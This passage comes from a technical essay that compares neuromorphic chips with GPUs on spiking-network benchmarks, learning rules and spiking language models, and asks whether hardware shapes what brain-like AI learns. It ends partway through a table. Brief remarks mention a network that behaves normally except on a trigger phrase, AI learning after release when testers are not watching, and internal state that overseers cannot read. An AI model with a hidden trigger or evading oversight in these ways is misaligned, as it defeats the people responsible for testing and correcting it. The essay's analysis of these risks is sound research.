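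The calculator example shows that imitating a mechanism can take far more computation than doing what the mechanism does. The large amount of computation needed to emulate a brain is therefore poor evidence that human-level AI needs special hardware. But the example doesn't show that one graphics card is enough. Someone could accept the point and still think human-level AI needs hundreds or thousands of cards, as Cannell's figures imply.

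### Where this leaves silicon spiking chips

Chirimuuta does not support the claim that brain-like AI requires neuromorphic hardware, at least as far as existing chips are concerned. She points out that neuromorphic designs are brain-like only if one ignores chemical signalling and identifies the brain's activity with spikes. Chips such as Loihi 2 and BrainScaleS-2 leave out neurotransmitters, glia and chemical sensors, just as GPUs do. If those are essential, silicon spikes will not make up for their absence.

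The same goes for the machine that *The Dimensionality Gap* proposes as a remedy, which would stack spiking circuits in at least ten layers and link them with light. Its first version would have a billion neurons, about 1% as many as the brain, and each would be a simplified electrical version of a biological neuron. Some engineers have tried materials closer to biology, such as organic membranes with structures like the ion channels of a nerve cell. Chirimuuta thinks even these probably fall short of human-like AGI, because they are not alive. She thinks the only feasible path is synthetic biology, but that overcoming its technical challenges is unrealistic at present. She leaves open whether future analog or quantum computers might come closer than digital ones.

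If Byrnes is right, however, a GPU is enough. Neuromorphic chips matter most in a case between his view and Chirimuuta's, where the brain's important algorithms use sparse spikes but not detailed chemistry, and GPUs handle sparse spikes so badly that cost becomes a serious obstacle. Cannell's objection about memory points toward this case, but only measurements can show how much time and energy a spiking chip saves. His objection is also about how many GPUs the algorithm needs, and 100 of them could still run it, though a spiking chip would do so for less money.

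## The same network run on neuromorphic chips and on GPUs

Cannell's objection about memory implies that GPUs will run sparse spiking networks slowly and waste energy. Researchers have tested this by running one network on several machines and comparing its activity, speed and energy use. Their experiments also bear on the strong shaping claim, because they show whether the same network behaves differently on different chips.

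Most of this work uses Potjans and Diesmann's 2014 model of the cortical microcircuit, the local network beneath one square millimetre of the brain's surface. The model has 77,169 leaky integrate-and-fire neurons in four layers, and about 300 million synapses. Each layer has an excitatory population, whose spikes make other neurons more likely to fire, and an inhibitory population, whose spikes make them less likely to. The neurons are connected at random, with probabilities from anatomical studies. In a smaller model, neurons can't have both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of connecting to one another.

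### SpiNNaker against a computer cluster

Van Albada, Rowley and colleagues ran the microcircuit on SpiNNaker, a digital neuromorphic machine from the University of Manchester that links many small processors through a network built for spikes. They compared the results with those of NEST, a simulation program, on a cluster of ordinary processors (*Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker*, 2018).

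They simulated ten seconds of activity, discarded the first second, and calculated three statistics for each population: how often each neuron fired, how irregularly it fired, and whether pairs of neurons tended to fire together, measured by their correlation. Irregularity is the standard deviation of the intervals between a neuron's spikes divided by their mean. It is 0 for a neuron that fires exactly every 100 milliseconds and about 1 for one that fires at random moments.

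To compare two machines, the team used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another:

D = Σ_i P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

Here P_i is the share of neurons that fall into bin i in the reference simulation, and Q_i is the share in the simulation under test. D is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Suppose half the neurons in the reference fire slowly and half quickly, but in the simulation under test 60% fire slowly and 40% quickly. Then D = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.02.

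Each simulation draws its connections at random, so a small divergence could arise by chance. The team therefore also ran the reference version of NEST several times with different random seeds. SpiNNaker's results diverged from the reference about as much as the runs with different seeds diverged from each other.

The neuromorphic machine, SpiNNaker, had no advantage over NEST in speed or energy use. It took 20 seconds to simulate one second of activity, while NEST took about 3 seconds at its fastest. SpiNNaker's total energy use came to 5.9 microjoules per synaptic event (the arrival of a spike at a synapse). NEST's came to 5.8 at its most efficient setting, which took 4.6 seconds per simulated second.

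SpiNNaker was slow partly because its designers had planned for a different kind of network. They expected time steps of 1 millisecond and 1,000 incoming synapses per neuron, but the microcircuit needs steps of 0.1 milliseconds and has nearly 10,000 synapses per neuron. By the team's rough count, a processor has 200,000 clock cycles per millisecond and would normally use 20,000 for neurons and 180,000 for synapses. With ten times as many steps and synapses, it needs 200,000 for neurons and 1,800,000 for synapses, ten times as many as it has. Other overheads doubled the slowdown to a factor of twenty.

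### The same network on GPUs

Later that year, *GPUs Outperform Current HPC and Neuromorphic Solutions* (Knight and Nowotny, 2018) repeated the comparison on four Nvidia GPUs. It used the same three statistics and again found divergences about as large as those between runs with different random seeds.

The fastest GPU, a Tesla V100 for data centres, took about 2 seconds per simulated second. Even a cheap gaming card ran faster than SpiNNaker. The Jetson TX2, a small board for robots and similar devices, used the least energy, at 0.30 microjoules per synaptic event. That is about a twentieth of what SpiNNaker used, though the Jetson ran about 25 times slower than real time. Knight and Nowotny measured the Jetson's power at the mains socket. They had no physical access to the V100, so they estimated its 0.47 microjoules per synaptic event from readings on another computer.

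### Why the individual spikes differ

The researchers in these studies did not expect a particular neuron to fire at the same moment on both machines. Each simulation drew its own connections at random, so neuron 500 on SpiNNaker had different neighbours from neuron 500 in NEST. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes the same problem when only the software changes. A new method of building the network used random numbers differently, so the same seed produced different wiring, and the researchers could compare only the statistics.

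Identical wiring would keep two runs alike only briefly. Networks of this kind are chaotic, so tiny differences grow until the runs share little but their overall statistics. Suppose a neuron fires one spike on the first machine that it doesn't fire on the second. The spike reaches about 3,900 other neurons. If it makes one in a thousand of them fire, about 4 extra spikes follow a millisecond or two later, then 16, then 64. After eight rounds there would be more than 65,000, nearly one for every neuron in the model. In practice inhibition keeps the total number of spikes steady, but by then neurons throughout the network are firing at different times on the two machines.

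Rounding is enough to produce that first spike. SpiNNaker stores a typical excitatory connection strength of 0.0878 nanoamperes as 0.0869 or 0.0859, depending on the population, which is 1% or 2% too low. GPUs also round, so their results can depend on the order in which they add numbers. If a machine keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice still gives 100, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. A neuron whose threshold lies between those totals fires only in the second case.

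Analog chips have another source of error, called device mismatch. Manufacturing leaves circuits of the same design slightly different, so each neuron has its own threshold and time constant. The neuron in the earlier example had a threshold of 15 millivolts and fired after 27.7 milliseconds. If its threshold were 2% higher, at 15.3 millivolts, it would fire after 29.0 milliseconds. The delay recurs with every spike, so the neuron also fires less often than it should. Across a large population, the effects of high and low thresholds can partly cancel, so the overall statistics may still match.

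### Real time and beyond

SpiNNaker soon became fast enough to run the microcircuit at biological speed. Rhodes, Peres and colleagues (2019) did this in *Real-time cortical simulation on neuromorphic hardware*, finishing each 0.1-millisecond step in 0.1 milliseconds. They gave neurons and synapses separate processors, and any processor that ran out of time discarded the spikes it hadn't yet handled. This lost 0.76% of synaptic events when the network received random background input, and 2.98% when the input was constant. With random input, the three statistics still matched NEST's well.

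The energy per event fell to about 0.63 microjoules, roughly a ninth of the earlier figure. About 70% of that was energy the machine used just by being switched on. The chips were the same as before, so the gains came from software and from using more of the machine. *Building on models*, which looks back at research with the microcircuit, similarly argues that good performance on such hardware takes work at every level, from how people define the problem to how the processors communicate.

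*Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) collects the later results. Some come from field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose digital circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. The fastest, neuroAIx, links 35 FPGAs. Ordinary processors have also simulated the network faster than real time, as *Sub-realtime simulation of a neuronal network of natural density* (2021) describes.

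| Machine | Year | Seconds per simulated second | Microjoules per synaptic event | Basis of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2018 | 20 | 5.9 | Measured |
| Processor cluster with NEST | 2018 | 4.6 | 5.8 | Measured, plus an estimate for the network switch |
| Tesla V100 GPU | 2018 | About 2 | 0.47 | Estimated |
| Jetson TX2 GPU | 2018 | About 25 | 0.30 | Measured |
| SpiNNaker, new software | 2019 | 1 | 0.63 | Measured |
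| Server processors | 2021 | 0.53 | 0.48 | Measured |
| IBM INC-3000 FPGA cluster | 2022 | 0.25 | 0.284 | Measured later |
| RTX 4090 GPU | 2023 | 0.27 | 0.074 | Estimated later for the same workstation |
| neuroAIx FPGA cluster | 2023 | 0.05 | 0.048 | Measured |

On these figures, the date of an experiment predicts energy use better than the type of machine does. The best FPGA cluster uses about two thirds as much energy as a gaming GPU from the same year, a much smaller gap than one would expect from Cannell's argument.

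However, the comparison is unfair to SpiNNaker, whose chips use a 130-nanometre manufacturing process. The RTX 4090 uses a 5-nanometre process, which fits in far more transistors. Senk and colleagues calculate that SpiNNaker's design would beat all recent processors and GPUs if it improved as conventional chips did in moving to the same process. This projection depends on the software keeping up with the hardware, but it suggests that the architecture has advantages that don't show in chips made with the older process.

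GPUs may also be near a limit on speed for this network. The software that Knight and Nowotny used has to start four programs on the GPU for each step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds. The starts therefore take at least 10 microseconds per step, and each step covers 100 microseconds of activity. However quickly the GPU calculates, the simulation can't run much more than ten times faster than the brain, whereas neuroAIx already runs twenty times faster than the brain.

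We can use these measurements to check the six megawatts that *The Dimensionality Gap* gives as its highest figure for emulating a brain. At 10^14 synaptic events per second, the RTX 4090's energy per event implies 7.4 megawatts, and neuroAIx's implies 4.8. A real brain simulation would probably need more, since spikes would have to travel between many machines. Six megawatts therefore looks about right for simulating every synapse with present techniques, and the preprint's lower figure of 60 kilowatts looks optimistic. Spiking hardware of the kind tested here would reduce the power needed only modestly.

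### Where neuromorphic chips pull ahead

The microcircuit is hard for neuromorphic machines to simulate because each spike has so many destinations. These machines do better on some other networks. In 2025, researchers put a model of the whole fruit fly brain, with wiring traced from a real fly, on Intel's Loihi 2. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which simulates a worm's nervous system on the same type of chip, gives the fly model's size as roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on 12 chips.

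According to *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025), the fly model ran about 3 to 350 times faster on Loihi 2 than in Brian 2, a standard simulation program. The speedup was greatest when few neurons fired, as expected of an event-driven chip. Most neurons had similar average firing rates on both, though there were noticeable differences. This comparison is more demanding than the microcircuit one because researchers can check each neuron against its known counterpart.

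Using a small network can also give neuromorphic chips an advantage. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a single SpiNNaker2 chip ran each step of a small spiking network 100 to 1,000 times faster than a consumer GPU or processor. The GPU used the most energy, 15 to 18 joules for 150 steps. Its time per step hardly changed with the size of the network, so it probably spent most of that time on fixed overheads like those described above. A larger network would spread those overheads over more useful work.

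BrainScaleS-1, an earlier relative of the mixed-signal chip described in the first section, is the most brain-like machine in the group. It gives each neuron its own analog circuit and runs 10,000 times faster than biology. Senk and colleagues report that it used at most 0.012 microjoules per synaptic event, a quarter of neuroAIx's figure. But it has only 43 million synapse circuits and the full microcircuit needs 300 million, so researchers shrank the network. They also replaced its synapse equations with ones that suited the circuits.

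That makes BrainScaleS-1 a poor test of whether the same network behaves the same way on analog hardware. It also shows that hardware can shape a model simply because people change the model to fit the hardware. SpiNNaker could run the original model because it is a programmable digital computer. But that also makes it a weak test of whether hardware shapes a network, since few people would expect a network to be transformed by moving it from one digital processor to another.

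### What matching statistics leave open

The three statistics can miss changes that would matter in a brain. Senk and colleagues cite a study in which replacing the varied connection strengths within the microcircuit with their averages left the correlations unchanged. A machine could therefore lose the differences between individual synapses and still pass.

This does no harm in the microcircuit, where the differences between connection strengths are random and store nothing. But in a trained network those differences hold much of what it has learned, so a chip that stored them too coarsely might reproduce normal-looking activity and lose the memories. Some simulations, including the one on IBM's cluster, even save space by regenerating connections from a random-number generator as needed. That wouldn't work for a network that had learned anything. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations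 on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) uses explicit data for every synapse, partly to keep the comparison between machines fair.

Knight and Nowotny also ran a second network, whose connections changed with experience. After 2,000 simulated seconds on a GPU, its average connection strength was 46.25 picoamperes, compared with 45.65 in an older simulation on a processor cluster, and neurons fired 8.8 times a second in both. Learning therefore had nearly the same overall result on two conventional machines. But the network had no task, so nobody could test whether it had learned the same thing on both.

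The microcircuit has no task either. It receives featureless background input and produces activity like that of a resting patch of cortex. So far, experiments that run a fixed network on different digital hardware have found that its measured activity stays mostly the same, while speed and energy use can change by large factors. That counts against the strong shaping claim for these networks. It is much weaker evidence about what a brain-like AGI would learn or want, because nobody has built one to run on either kind of machine.

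### Language models

*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) adapts a language model to run on the Loihi 2 chip. The model avoids multiplying large tables of numbers, the operation GPUs do best. The paper compares it with a more conventional language model on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU board for use outside data centres.

When reading a prompt, Loihi 2 handled at least twice as many tokens (words or parts of words) per second and used about half the energy per token. When writing a reply one token at a time, it was almost three times as fast, again with about half the energy. These are hardware benchmarks, though the researchers were still optimising the system. The comparison can't show how much of the gain is due to the chip, because the model differs too.

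The paper also reports results for the same model on an H100 GPU. Loihi 2 wrote replies three times as fast and used at most a fourteenth of the energy per token. The H100 read prompts faster, but it used less energy than Loihi 2 only when the prompts were long. This pattern fits Cannell's argument. To write one token, a GPU has to fetch the model's connection strengths from memory and does little computation with each, but when it reads a long prompt, it can use each one for many tokens. Loihi 2's advantage in writing replies would probably shrink if the H100 answered many users at once, because the GPU could then also reuse what it fetches.

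Other groups have done the reverse and trained spiking language models on GPUs. Examples include SpikingBrain (2025) and the Spike-driven Large Language Model (April 2026).

Energy savings reported for spiking language models run on GPUs call for more caution than the Loihi 2 results, because researchers usually calculate them rather than measure them. They count the operations the model would need on a suitable spiking chip and multiply by an assumed energy per operation. Suppose a conventional model performs a billion multiply-adds per token at 5 units of energy each, and a spiking version needs only 300 million additions at 1 unit each. The calculated energy per token is 5 billion units for the conventional model and 300 million for the spiking version, a nearly 17-fold saving.

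But this calculation leaves out the energy used to fetch data from memory. If every operation also requires a fetch from outside the chip, which Leugering puts at about 1,000 times the energy of an addition, the totals become 1,005 billion units and 300.3 billion, and the saving falls to just over threefold. A chip that stores all its connection strengths beside its circuits could avoid most of this energy use, but an operation count isn't evidence that anyone has built one large enough.

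Calculated energy figures can also be too high. For the microcircuit on IBM's cluster, *NeuroRing* (2026) lists 783 nanojoules per synaptic event, which is probably a worst-case estimate from manufacturers' data sheets. Senk and colleagues reran the simulation and found that it used 284 nanojoules per event.

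## How far hardware shapes what a network learns

The cortical microcircuit has no task, so it can't show whether a chip affects what a network learns. Researchers have to train spiking networks to find that out. Training methods differ mainly in what information has to reach each synapse before it can change correctly.

### Converting a conventional network

The simplest method is to train a conventional network on GPUs and then translate it into spikes. Suppose a unit in the original network outputs 3 through a connection of strength 0.2, so the next unit receives 0.6. In the spiking version, the unit sends three spikes that each add 0.2, for the same total.

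Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Spike-driven Large Language Model*, converted Meta's Llama 2 language models in this way. They rounded each neuron's output to a whole number and sent it as a series of spikes. When the scale ran from 0 to 15, neurons in one layer sent an average of 7.52 spikes over 15 time steps, which leaves an event-driven chip few silent moments to exploit. Centring the scale on zero and allowing negative spikes reduced the average to 1.78 spikes over 8 steps.

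The converted model with 7 billion parameters averaged 66.4% on six question-answering tests, compared with 70.4% for the original. The converted model with 13 billion parameters averaged 70.5%, compared with 73.2% for the original. (The paper prints 80.69 for the larger original, but the six scores beside it average 73.2.) Because the spikes add up to exactly the rounded numbers, the loss must come from the rounding, which also affected the connection strengths. A non-spiking version of the smaller model, rounded to 4-bit numbers by an existing method, scored 59.7%.

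A converted network doesn't need to learn on the chip, which only has to store fixed connection strengths. What the model knows and tends to do comes from its training on GPUs. If the original learned to flatter users, the spiking copy presumably would too.

### Surrogate gradients

Most conventional networks learn by backpropagation, which calculates how much each connection contributed to an error. Suppose an output unit gives 1.2 when the right answer is 1.0, and a hidden unit feeds it through a connection of strength 0.5. The hidden unit's share of the error is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Each connection into the hidden unit then changes in proportion to 0.1 times the input it carried.

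A synapse in the first layer therefore needs both the error at the output and the strength of a connection in a later layer. A GPU can read both from memory. On most neuromorphic chips, as in the brain, signals cross a synapse in only one direction, so the designer has to find another way to send this information back.

Spikes also make backpropagation difficult because the derivative of a neuron's output with respect to its input is zero everywhere except at the firing threshold, where it is undefined. Suppose a neuron fires when its input exceeds 0.5, and its input is now 0.45. Raising the input to 0.46 would not make the neuron fire, so backpropagation computes a gradient of zero and does not adjust the connections that supply the input.

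A surrogate gradient is a smooth substitute for that derivative. One simple version calculates corrections as if the output rose steadily from 0 to 1 as the input did. Raising the input from 0.45 to 0.46 then changes the output used in the calculation, so training can push the neuron towards firing. The network still sends all-or-nothing spikes when it runs.

If the task unfolds over time, backpropagation also has to store the network's state at every time step and then work back from the last step to the first. Rostami, Vogginger and colleagues (2022) point out in *E-prop on SpiNNaker 2* that this is difficult on small devices, because the memory needed grows with the length of the recording and no connection can change until the recording has ended. Each core of SpiNNaker 2, the successor to the Manchester machine, has only 128 kilobytes of memory.

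### Rules that use local signals

A local rule changes a synapse using only signals available at that synapse. The best known is spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), which neuroscientists have observed in living neurons. The connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving neuron and weakens if it fires shortly after. In a typical version, the change shrinks exponentially as the gap between the spikes grows. With a maximum change of 0.01 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds changes the strength by 0.01 × e^(−10/20), or about 0.006.

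Chips can easily supply the spike timings that spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP) uses, and Patel and colleagues cite Intel's Loihi as a chip with built-in circuits for such learning. But the rule doesn't depend on whether the network gave the right answer. It strengthens connections between neurons that tend to fire in sequence, whether or not the sequence is useful.

E-prop, which Bellec and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds information about errors. It changes the synapse from neuron i to neuron j by

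Δw_ji = −η Σ_t L_j(t) ē_ji(t)

where η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. L_j is the learning signal, which measures how neuron j should have behaved differently:

L_j(t) = Σ_k B_jk (y_k(t) − y*_k(t))

Here y_k is the network's output for category k, y*_k is the correct output, and B_jk determines how much an error in that category counts for neuron j.

The other factor, the eligibility trace, belongs to a single synapse. For a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron it is

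e_ji(t) = ψ_j(t) z̄_i(t − 1)

where z̄_i is a fading record of the spikes that neuron i has sent, and ψ_j is the surrogate gradient, which is generally largest when neuron j is near its threshold. The bar over e in the update means that the trace is itself smoothed over time. A large trace means that this synapse has recently been in a position to affect whether neuron j fires.

Suppose a network receives the spoken word "yes" and outputs 0.3 for "yes" and 0.7 for "no", when the correct outputs are 1 and 0. If neuron j has a B of 0.5 for "yes" and −0.2 for "no", its learning signal is 0.5 × (−0.7) + (−0.2) × 0.7 = −0.49. If a synapse onto j has a trace of 0.8 and η is 0.01, its weight increases by about 0.004. A synapse that has carried no recent spikes has a trace of zero and doesn't change.

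E-prop leaves out a spike's later effects through other neurons, which makes it somewhat less accurate, but it doesn't need a record of the whole sequence. Real-time recurrent learning, which is exact and, like e-prop, runs forward in time, uses memory that grows with the cube of the number of neurons, while e-prop's grows with the square. For 120 neurons, that is roughly 1.7 million stored numbers compared with 14,000, before constant factors.

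A chip can compute the eligibility trace at the synapse, but the learning signal has to come from the output neurons. Rostami and colleagues also set each feedback weight B equal to the strength of the corresponding output connection, because this gave better accuracy than random values. So their version of a largely local rule still uses some information from another part of the network.

Other researchers have tried to avoid such borrowing. In *Event-Driven Random Back-Propagation*, Neftci, Augustine and colleagues (2017) used random feedback, building on the finding that deep networks can learn without exact gradients. In *EqSpike*, Martin, Ernoult and colleagues (2021) used only local computations and reached 97.6% accuracy in simulation on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Using only local computations is evidently no great obstacle on a task that easy, but harder tasks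 may need more precise information about errors.

### Backpropagation on Loihi

Loihi's learning circuits suit local rules, so backpropagation is awkward to run on the chip. *The backpropagation algorithm implemented on spiking neuromorphic hardware* (Renner, Sheldon and colleagues, 2024) nevertheless describes a network that learned by backpropagation entirely on Loihi. The network had 400 inputs, 400 hidden neurons and 10 outputs.

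Errors travelled back through a separate set of connections, which received the same changes as the forward connections so that the strengths of the two sets stayed equal. Loihi's spikes can't be negative, so the network calculated each error twice, once as output minus target and once as target minus output. A ring of 12 neurons controlled the timing. One spike travelled round the ring, and as each neuron fired, particular layers became able to respond. With this timing, Loihi could perform backpropagation using a local rule that changes a connection when both of its neurons fire together.

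Loihi also has a "reinforcement channel", which sends one signal to every synapse at once. Renner and colleagues used it to signal whether the current step was for strengthening or weakening synapses, so it worked as a timer. A designer could also use the channel for reward, as its name suggests.

The network averaged 95.7% accuracy on MNIST. On harder images of clothing, it scored 79%, compared with 84.4% for a conventional network of the same size. The team reports that the chip lost no accuracy compared with an equivalent program on a GPU, so the gap on clothing probably comes from the simplified all-or-nothing units and not from the chip. They tested only three layers and don't know whether the error information would be preserved through many more.

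Backpropagation can also run in analog memory. *Hardware implementation of backpropagation using progressive gradient descent for in situ training* (van Doremaele, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that updates the layers progressively, so it doesn't have to store the derivatives that backpropagation normally keeps.

### Two learning rules on SpiNNaker 2

Rostami and colleagues used e-prop on a prototype of SpiNNaker 2 to train a network of 120 recurrent neurons to recognise ten spoken command words among other words and noise. They divided the synapses among 12 cores, which exchanged only spikes during the 100 time steps of each recording and passed on the errors at the end. The network reached 91.12% accuracy in a single run, while the same rule in ordinary software averaged 91.2% over ten runs.

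Training on the prototype took more than 24 days, while a GPU took about two hours when it processed 100 recordings at a time. The researchers estimated that the GPU would need 17 days if it learned from one recording at a time, as a device in someone's home would. Much of the GPU's advantage therefore came from processing many recordings together.

SpiNNaker 2 can run backpropagation too. *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024) describes training a network on the chip with EventProp, an algorithm that sends errors back only at the moments when neurons fired. The network had 120 hidden neurons and sorted points in a yin-yang pattern into three classes, which a network without hidden layers gets only about 64% right. Its accuracy on the chip closely matched that of an equivalent off-chip simulation.

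The packets that send errors backwards in this system can hold positive and negative decimal numbers, which biological spikes can't. Like the first SpiNNaker, the machine is so programmable that it is only a weak test of whether hardware shapes what a network learns.

### An analog chip in the loop

BrainScaleS-2 is a tougher test because its neurons are physical circuits, each with its own flaws. Cramer, Billaudelle and colleagues (2020), in *Surrogate gradients for analog neuromorphic computing*, trained it with a conventional computer in the loop. The chip ran the network on an image while the computer recorded the spikes and voltages. The computer then used surrogate gradients to calculate new connection strengths and wrote them to the chip.

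Using measured voltages lets training compensate for device mismatch. The neuron in the earlier example has a threshold that is 2% too high, so it fires after 29.0 milliseconds instead of 27.7. If its late spikes lead to errors, training can strengthen its incoming connections. Making them 2% stronger raises the input by the same proportion as the threshold and restores the original timing. Cramer and colleagues tested this by deliberately miscalibrating the chip's neurons, and found that training corrected for the differences.

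On MNIST, with images reduced to 16 by 16 pixels, the chip scored 97.2%, the same network in software scored 97.5%, and a conventional network of the same size scored 98.1%. On spoken digits, the chip scored 76.2% and the software 71.2%. The software classified all of its training examples correctly, while the chip classified 96.6% of them correctly, so the chip's imprecision may have kept it from memorising them. When the researchers artificially varied the training examples, a standard remedy for memorising, the difference between the chip's and the software's scores nearly vanished.

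| Chip | Training method | Task | Accuracy on the chip | Accuracy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi | Backpropagation on the chip | Clothing images | 79% | 84.4%, conventional network |
| SpiNNaker 2 prototype | E-prop on the chip | Spoken commands | 91.12% | 91.2%, same rule in software |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Surrogate gradients in the loop | Handwritten digits | 97.2% | 97.5%, same network in software |
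| BrainScaleS-2 | Surrogate gradients in the loop | Spoken digits | 76.2% | 71.2%, same network in software |
| BrainScaleS-2 | The same, with varied examples | Spoken digits | 80.6% | 79.9%, same network in software |

Training in the loop goes back at least to *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017), which describes backpropagation on an earlier BrainScaleS machine. *Gradient-based methods for spiking physical systems* (2023) reviews three gradient methods that researchers have run on BrainScaleS-2. The methods that calculated exact gradients from spike times were slightly less accurate than surrogate gradients. *Scalable Network Emulation on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) applies in-the-loop training to networks divided into parts, using satellite images as well as handwritten digits.

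These experiments are good evidence that the chip does not determine the learning rule, since designers have chosen to run both local rules and exact backpropagation on Loihi. The experiments also count against the strong shaping claim, because the same rule gave similar accuracy on the chip and in software wherever researchers compared the two closely. But the largest network had only a few hundred hidden neurons, and learning to recognize digits is very different from learning to plan.

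### Do spiking networks learn different representations?

Two networks can be equally accurate but work differently inside. One might recognise a cow by its shape and the other by the grass around it. The difference would show only with an unusual photograph, such as one of a cow on a beach.

Li and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering the Representation of Spiking Neural Networks Trained with Surrogate Gradient*, looked inside image-recognition networks with a method called centered kernel alignment (CKA). It starts by showing the same images to both networks. For a layer in the first network, it makes a table K of how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of images, a and b. It makes a table M for a layer in the second network. After subtracting the averages from each table, the score is

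CKA = Σ K_ab M_ab / √(Σ K_ab² × Σ M_ab²)

with each sum taken over all pairs. The score is 1 if the two tables match up to a scaling factor, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Two networks that both treat a pair of cats as alike and a lorry as different will tend to score highly, even if the neurons that respond have nothing else in common. This makes the method suitable for comparing spiking neurons with conventional units.

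Li and colleagues found that residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, strongly affected how similar spiking and conventional representations were. In networks with these shortcuts, the similarity rose and fell in a regular pattern, because the shortcuts repeatedly brought the spiking network's representations back towards the conventional ones. They also found that representations changed more from one time step to the next in deeper layers.

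So spikes do change a network's internal representations, but an architectural choice unrelated to spikes can remove much of the difference. The comparison also tests the algorithm, not the chip. A direct test of hardware would train the same spiking network on an analog chip and in software, then compare the layers of the two versions.

Even a high CKA score would offer only limited reassurance about safety. The score pools many pairs of inputs, so it would barely change if the networks differed on one input in a million. A network that behaved normally except when given a particular phrase could score almost the same as one that always behaved normally. In image recognition, both networks also learn from the same labels, so the experiment can't show whether spiking and conventional agents would develop different goals.

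### Energy and wiring costs in software

Physical limits can change what a network learns, and the best evidence for this comes from networks without special hardware. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali and colleagues (2022) showed networks handwritten digits in a predictable order and trained them to use as little energy as possible, measured by the size of the total input to each unit.

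The networks developed predictive coding, in which some units anticipate the next input and cancel the part they expect. If a pixel is about to contribute +1 to a unit and a prediction contributes −1, the total is 0 and uses no energy. Only unexpected inputs still use much energy. Many neuroscientists think the brain does something similar. Ali and colleagues did not build in the special hierarchy of connections that theorists had often assumed the brain needed for this. When they disabled parts of the trained networks, they found fast predictions between neighbouring sensory units and slower ones that drew on evidence over time.

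Achterberg and colleagues (2023), in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*, penalised wiring instead. They gave each unit a position in an imaginary three-dimensional space and penalised long connections more than short ones. Based on distance alone, the penalty for a connection of strength 0.5 is 2 if it spans a distance of 4, but 0.5 if it spans a distance of 1. The full penalty also depended on how easily signals could pass between the two units through other units. The task was to remember a goal and then choose which of two moves led towards it.

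Training produced modular networks, with densely connected clusters and few links between them. Units with similar functions ended up near each other, and individual units responded to combinations of features, as many neurons in the primate cortex do. Networks trained with an ordinary penalty on connection strength, which ignored distance, were less modular.

Both experiments ran in software, where the "distance" between units was a number in a table rather than the length of a wire. The constraint had its effect because the researchers included it in the quantity that training minimised. A GPU can therefore produce these brain-like features if a programmer adds the right penalty. A chip whose long wires use more energy won't produce them if that energy use doesn't affect training.

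To make their networks on the BrainScaleS-2 chip fire rarely, Cramer and colleagues added a penalty based on the square of the number of spikes from each hidden neuron. By adjusting its strength, they obtained accurate networks whose spike counts differed by more than a factor of ten. The chip ran the networks that fired often as well as those that fired rarely.

Hardware can give designers a reason to add such penalties. People who work with a chip that saves energy only when its neurons are silent will care more about silence than people who use GPUs, and they may also favour ideas that are easier to test on the chip. This is a reasonable defence of the weak shaping claim. But the chip's influence acts through designers, who can ignore it, whereas the brain had to evolve within limits on energy and wiring.

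Some brain-like organisation may arise without a special penalty or a spiking chip. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed, holds that the brain has many specialised processes and that information becomes conscious when a shared "workspace" makes it available to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues (July 2026) report signs of such a workspace in language models on conventional hardware. Their finding makes it harder to argue that this kind of organisation depends on brain-like circuits. But shared access to information is a functional property, so finding it would not by itself show that a language model is conscious or has human motives.

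### Sparsity, locality and recurrence

Neuromorphic hardware favours sparsity more directly than any other feature, because an event-driven chip does less work when fewer neurons fire. Sparsity can also arise when training does not penalise firing. In the Loihi network, the 400 hidden neurons produced only about 110 spikes per image, simply because the units were all-or-nothing. Sparsity might make a network easier to interpret if each active neuron stands for something recognisable, but saving energy does not guarantee this.

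Locality matters more for safety because chips that run local learning rules efficiently also make it practical for a system to keep learning after its release, when its testers are no longer watching. Backpropagation on Loihi required duplicate connections, doubled error calculations and a ring of timing neurons, and a local rule needs less of this machinery. A GPU can run the same local rules, so neuromorphic hardware makes learning after release more tempting but isn't necessary for it.

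The pressure towards recurrence is weaker. A spiking neuron's voltage carries information from one moment to the next without fetching it from distant memory, which favours networks that keep a running internal state. This could matter for oversight, because people can read the text a language model writes while it works on a problem but can't read a voltage in the same way. Designers can also turn this memory off, as Renner and colleagues did by setting Loihi's time constants so that no neuron carried its input over to the next step.

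Sparsity, locality and recurrence all concern how a network computes and learns, but in each training experiment a person supplied the goal, usually as a set of correct labels. E-prop makes the separation between learning method and goal especially clear, because its eligibility trace is the part that suits local hardware, while the goal enters through the learning signal. Béna and colleagues note that EventProp can work with rewards instead of labels, which would let a chip train an agent.

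## What neuromorphic machines are used for and where brain-like AI is built

Researchers have trained only tiny networks on neuromorphic chips, but the largest neuromorphic machines can hold millions or billions of neurons. If the hardware were drawing people towards brain-like AI, we should see signs of it in the work done on these machines.

### The largest machines

Rhodes told Scallan that researchers use neuromorphic systems for the kinds of tasks AI does and for simulating parts of the brain to understand it. The operators of the largest machines also use them for a good deal of scientific computing that has little to do with either.

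| Machine | Size | Current or planned work |
|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker, Manchester | Over 1 million processor cores | Brain simulation, robotics, machine learning |
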